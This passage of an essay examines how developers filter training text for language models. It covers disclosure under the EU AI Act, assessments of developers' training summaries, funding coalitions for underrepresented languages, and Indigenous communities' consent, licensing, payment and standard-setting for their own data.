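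Developers could also publish removal rates by group. Ziems and colleagues note that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics, but developers seldom report this. The Olmo 3 team published how many documents remained after each step, and it could break these counts down by region, dialect or type of author. For English, a developer could start with the websites that Lucy and colleagues labelled by their owners' occupation and country. Publishing these rates wouldn't change the corpus, so it couldn't lower a model's scores, but the fisherman's page would stay in only if someone acted on the figures.

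## Who should choose, and how could people left out gain a say?

A system that gives people a say has to let them refuse as well as take part. The Newfoundland fisherman who published a page about sea ice might like models to learn from it, while the Inuit hunter who taught the same subject aloud might not want any company to have the lesson.

Developers could keep choosing the text but disclose more about their choices. Funders could pay for data that doesn't exist yet. Communities could collect and license their own data, or set the standard a dataset has to meet. Organisations are now trying all four approaches, and several are involved in more than one.

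### Developers choose and disclose

There are good reasons to leave the choice with developers. They can train models to find out what a filter does, and the public can hold them responsible for the result. They also can't negotiate with the people who wrote billions of documents. If developers publish their methods, outsiders can check them, as Gururangan and colleagues did with GPT-3's filter.

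The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts:

- General information: who made the model, which kinds of data it learned from, and how much of each kind, within three very broad ranges.
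- Sources: the main datasets, with descriptions of scraped pages, users' data and synthetic data.
- Processing: steps that affect people's legal rights, mainly respecting copyright and removing illegal content.

For scraped pages, developers must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

The summary covers sources in much more detail than filtering. Developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and the Commission wrote the template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". A company could therefore comply without naming its reference corpus, its cutoff or the share of pages it removed. The list of domains doesn't show what a filter removed either, because it ranks sites by how much the developer scraped. A site could appear on it even if a filter had discarded most of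 its pages.

The fisherman's site would almost certainly be too small for the list. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used material from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. If a developer said no, he still wouldn't know whether a crawler had missed his page or a filter had rejected it.

Companies have complied unevenly. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab found none. The lab has graded 64 of the summaries, including these:

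| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went to developers of open models, who have fewer trade secrets to protect. The grades are for a form that has no questions about quality filters, so even an A+ doesn't show that a developer has disclosed how it filters text.

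AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), written when the lab had found about half as many summaries, describes the main problems. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. Some wording was too vague to check, such as a statement that a company "may use" a method to filter illegal content. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab acknowledges that one summary might legally cover both.

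Disclosure may improve now that the EU can enforce the rule. Since 2 August 2026, a company that breaks it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

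California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires high-level summaries of training datasets. It doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Elon Musk's company xAI wants a court to block enforcement of the law against it, and an appeal court had not published a decision by 28 November.

Developers have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since spammers could use a detailed description of a filter to write pages that pass it. This argument doesn't apply to removal rates by region or dialect, which would be of little use to spammers. But even if developers published those rates, they would still be the ones deciding what to remove.

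### Funders and laboratories pay for more data

Disclosure rules and filters can't supply text that nobody has written. Poor coverage of a language can do serious harm. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) links it to wrong medical advice in Hindi and to wrongful arrest after a mistranslation from Arabic. Many of the affected communities don't have the money to collect better data.

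On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations to improve AI in underrepresented languages. It includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, along with African and Indian language groups, government bodies and charities. Meta and the large Chinese AI companies are not among the signatories named in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

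The coalition aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of these languages use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. Its members have agreed to work on open language data, tests of progress, usable tools, and safeguards for privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's authority over its own data). They have promised to report on their progress.

The coalition's members plan to work out its structure and governance over the coming year. The joint text, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, doesn't set a budget, name the languages or define how well a tool must work before its users count towards the goal. A secretariat will track what each member has promised, and the foundation may nudge members to fill gaps, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).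 The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects the week before, but that money was for health, education and farming in general.

Google's Project Vaani is an example of what this kind of funding can pay for. It aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, with local partners making the recordings. Google's James Manyika told the Associated Press that the project is meant to capture dialects within languages. India has nearly 800 districts, so an even split would give each about 190 hours.

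At 150 words a minute, 150,000 hours of speech would come to about 1.35 billion words if someone transcribed all of it, roughly 2% of the Indonesian text in FineWeb2. The recordings are valuable because they contain ways of speaking that are rare on the web, but they would make little difference to a corpus of trillions of tokens unless a developer gave them extra weight.

A target that counts people also favours large languages, because serving one language with 50 million speakers adds as much to the total as serving 5,000 languages with 10,000 speakers each. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, supports this priority. It argues that money is scarce, so funders should first collect data that makes useful services possible for large groups. It would be hard to tell 50 million farmers to wait for a tool because a much smaller group had none. But under this rule, the Inuit hunter's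 language would be among the last served, and the coalition could reach its goal without serving it.

Another objection is that more data doesn't give speakers more control. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing* criticises the assumption that people are included once their language is in the training data. Someone else may still decide what counts as "working" and leave the speakers to deal with the mistakes. Bot Populi, an online publication on technology and development, calls taking part without any power to decide "extractive inclusion". Whether this describes the Gates coalition depends on how it will be governed, which it has yet to settle. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and other local groups have signed, but the text doesn't specify who will have a vote.

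### Communities build and license their own data

Speakers of a language can notice errors that outsiders miss. Chenai Chair, in remarks published by the AI Now Institute, described an AI tool that offered a name because it "sounded African". The name was a string of syllables from no language. Chair warns that the communities with the most experience of building language data now risk being excluded from its governance.

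Communities have chosen different terms for sharing their data. Volunteers wrote instructions for Aya, a project organised by Cohere's research arm, and any developer can use the resulting open dataset. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of its recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where communities can upload datasets and set their own terms.

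One argument for this approach is quality, since a far larger share of Aya than of a standard instruction dataset has cultural content. Communities can also make sure they benefit directly. The Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a project that lets people report emergencies in Chichewa, Chitumbuka or Chiyao from a basic mobile phone. The institute says this cuts response times from 72 hours to six. FineWeb2 has so little Chichewa from Malawi that a few thousand calls could add a great deal of everyday language, if the callers agreed to that use.

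Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the data about them and their cultures. Sunaŵi's *Terminology*, part of a wiki on AI and endangered languages, lists four widely used principles, known as CARE: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Sunaŵi, which grew out of a workshop in June 2026, gives "earned mistrust" as one reason conversations on the subject are difficult, because researchers have long taken from Indigenous communities. Nichols (2026) reports in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* that a gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, discussed how to build AI without extracting data.

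### How a community might give consent

Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets, sets out a process in Lacuna Fund's *Community Engagement Framework for Machine Learning Datasets* (2024). Suppose a team wants to record Inuit hunters in Labrador talking about ice. Applied to this case, the framework's four elements might work as follows:

1. The team identifies everyone involved: the hunters who would speak, the families who travel on the ice, and the people who might use the data, such as teachers or a rescue service.
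2. It asks the community for consent and lets its members help decide what to build. The hunters might want an archive for the local school and reject a public chatbot.
3. It brings in groups that can support the work, perhaps a university that can transcribe Inuttitut.
4. It prepares the community to own the dataset completely. Someone local would learn to run the archive and answer requests to use it.

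The second step only works if people can really refuse. The hunter might think that a learner should hear about ice from someone who can watch them cross it, or that some stories belong to one family. Taking the lesson anyway would be wrong, even if it improved the model. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) warns that collecting data from Indigenous and formerly colonised peoples can repeat past exploitation, even when the aim is to include them.

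Anyone who measures representation gaps needs to count communities that refused to share their text separately from those that were left out. If a developer promises to close every gap, a refusal counts as a shortfall, and staff have a reason to keep asking the community or to get its text elsewhere.

Sunaŵi defines consent as an ongoing say that people can revoke, but consent is harder to withdraw than to give. If the hunter changes his mind, the archive can delete the recording, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and a developer can't easily remove the recording's influence from a trained model. A community could reduce this problem by licensing its data for one model at a time, though it would still have to rely on the developer to keep the agreement or be able to afford a lawsuit.

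Open licences make withdrawal harder still. Creative Commons licences, the most common kind, cannot be revoked for anyone who follows their terms. Smith's *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* presents advice on making open licences compatible with Indigenous data sovereignty. The advice comes jointly from Creative Commons and Local Contexts, which works on Indigenous rights in data.

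The Gates coalition will face the same conflict. Its members want to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder" and to protect consent and data sovereignty. A community that publishes its recordings under an open licence gives the same permission to a local start-up and to the largest AI companies. If it requires everyone to ask first, it keeps control, but students and small developers may give up. The coalition could allow both kinds of dataset, but then its open collection would have gaps wherever communities preferred to keep control.

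It isn't always clear who can consent for a community. Its members may disagree, as the three speakers of African American Language did about stereotypes in C4. A council of elders might refuse to share recordings while younger speakers want an assistant that understands their language. Some governments might claim to speak for a minority, and state media already supply many of FineWeb2's Uyghur pages.

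One partial answer is to separate personal writing from shared knowledge. A young Inuk who writes a blog in Inuttitut could license it without asking anyone, but licensing a traditional story would need wider agreement. Many cases would fall in between, such as the hunter's lesson, which combines personal experience with what earlier generations taught.

### Credit and payment

People who give data away may see others profit from it. Bot Populi gives the example of Wikipedia, where volunteers maintain articles that companies train on, while little of the money returns to the encyclopedia.

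In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) define attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a model used a certain work in some way to produce an output. They argue that attribution could give people a reason to keep publishing and help users check sources, but that no single system can suit everyone. A freelance journalist may mainly want money, which a blanket licence for a whole archive could provide without tracing individual answers, while an expert building a reputation needs each answer to cite its source.

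Tracing a model's answer back to its training text is still a largely unsolved problem, and it requires developers to disclose what they trained on. One proposal for dividing payments uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each person's contribution adds across all the orders in which the contributions could arrive.

For example, suppose a model can't answer any of 100 questions about sea ice. After training on either the fisherman's page or the hunter's lesson, it answers 60 correctly, and after training on both it answers 80. Whoever comes first adds 60 and the other adds 20, so each has a Shapley value of (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. If the two had taught the same things, the second would add nothing and each would have a value of 30. With 100 people who all taught the same things, each would have a value of 0.6.

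This way of sharing money suits original work better than traditional knowledge, which is often valuable because many people have tested it and passed it on. Paying the community as a whole would avoid splitting the credit, but the community would then have to decide how to spend the money. Calculating exact shares is also impractical. Even 30 contributors produce more than a billion combinations to test, so real systems have to estimate.

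Individual payments for web text would probably be tiny. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the 9.7 billion documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after duplicates were removed, each would earn about 10 cents. That is too little to change the life of someone who wrote one page, or to persuade them to write another.

Groups may be able to bargain for more. Wührl and colleagues cite earlier calls for creators to form coalitions to negotiate. They also want the parties in each field to agree on what attribution should achieve, then test whether it achieves that. A community with the only large collection of recordings in its language would have something to bargain with, at least until it released them under an open licence. But publishers, platforms and AI companies have far more legal resources than most creators. Creators' interests also conflict, since a writer may want payment for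 training data and still use an AI tool trained on other people's work without payment.

### Communities set the standard

Communities could decide what they want from AI and work out what data that would take, instead of asking how much data a developer should include. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), a member of the Gates coalition, released a framework for this in 2026. CODI calls the data a community would need a "minimum viable dataset."

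CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* describes a framework written by specialists in AI, linguistics, Indigenous data governance and other fields. The framework is meant to help a community assess how well AI represents its language, choose its goals, identify missing data, and protect its ownership and consent. It also treats translation alone as insufficient.

An early draft shows how such a standard could work in practice. Vergnolle's *MVD Progression Roadmap* (2026), an April email to the working group, forwards a proposal by Grant McNulty with three tiers:

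| Tier | What it would support |
|---|---|
| 1. Search and discovery | Searchable text, spelling tools and a first presence online |
| 2. Responsive tools | Translation, speech recognition, and questions and answers |
| 3. Generative AI | Adapting a language model and generating cultural material |

A community would first pick a tier. The system would then show the minimum amount of data, the CARE requirements and the level of cultural quality for that tier. The community would compare these with what it already had and list what was missing. For example, if the first tier required 1,000 documents and a clear rule for approving new uses, a community with 400 documents and no such rule would need another 600 documents and an agreement about who approves new uses.

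Vergnolle suggested assessing existing data first and choosing a goal afterwards. The order could matter, since a community that starts with the list of tiers may feel it ought to aim for the third. One that starts with its own situation may decide that a searchable archive is enough, or that it wants no AI tools.

The advantage of this approach is that a small language doesn't have to match English. The hunter's community could have an adequate dataset for a school archive with a tiny fraction of the amount of text in FineWeb. The main weakness is that no developer has to follow the standard. A community could meet every requirement of the third tier, and a language-identification program could still mislabel its pages. A company might also stop improving its coverage of a language once it had reached the minimum. By the summer of 2026, CODI had finished only the first phase and still had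 to turn the framework into a practical toolkit.

The fisherman may gain little from any scheme organised by language, because English already has more data than any other language. Both CODI and the Gates Foundation mention dialect and slang, but the coalition's target is based on the number of speakers of underrepresented languages. Someone whose English gets a low score from a filter would need a standard for dialects, regions or kinds of knowledge.

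Such a standard shouldn't require equal shares for every view. Suppose some people believe that thick ice is always safe and others know that a current can weaken it. Splitting the training text evenly between them would spread a mistake that could kill someone. A rule of equal shares would also be easy to manipulate, because a group could double its share by dividing one opinion into two. It would also reserve space for abuse presented as a viewpoint.

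It makes more sense to ask whether a corpus covers people's languages, experiences and knowledge, and to judge factual claims by the evidence. That still leaves hard cases. An elder's account of the ice may conflict with a scientific survey because one of them is wrong, or because the survey team measured a different bay. Evidence alone can't settle disputes over values, so a curator would have to decide how much space to give each side.

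Communities may have the most influence over general-purpose models if they write the tests. Developers choose filters largely by benchmark scores, so a test that rewarded good advice about local ice would give them a reason to keep pages containing such advice, in any dialect. The signatories of the Gates commitment write that they need to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". In its statement on joining the coalition, CODI similarly asks developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

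The hunter could take part without giving a company the lesson. He and his neighbours could ask a model about crossing the bay in April, mark the answers as safe or dangerous, and publish only the score. Keeping the questions private would make it harder for a developer to train on them. One small test would have little effect on which filter a company chose for trillions of tokens, and the company could raise its score through post-training without changing the filter. Such tests would matter more if many communities wrote them and developers agreed, before training a model, to use the results when choosing its data.
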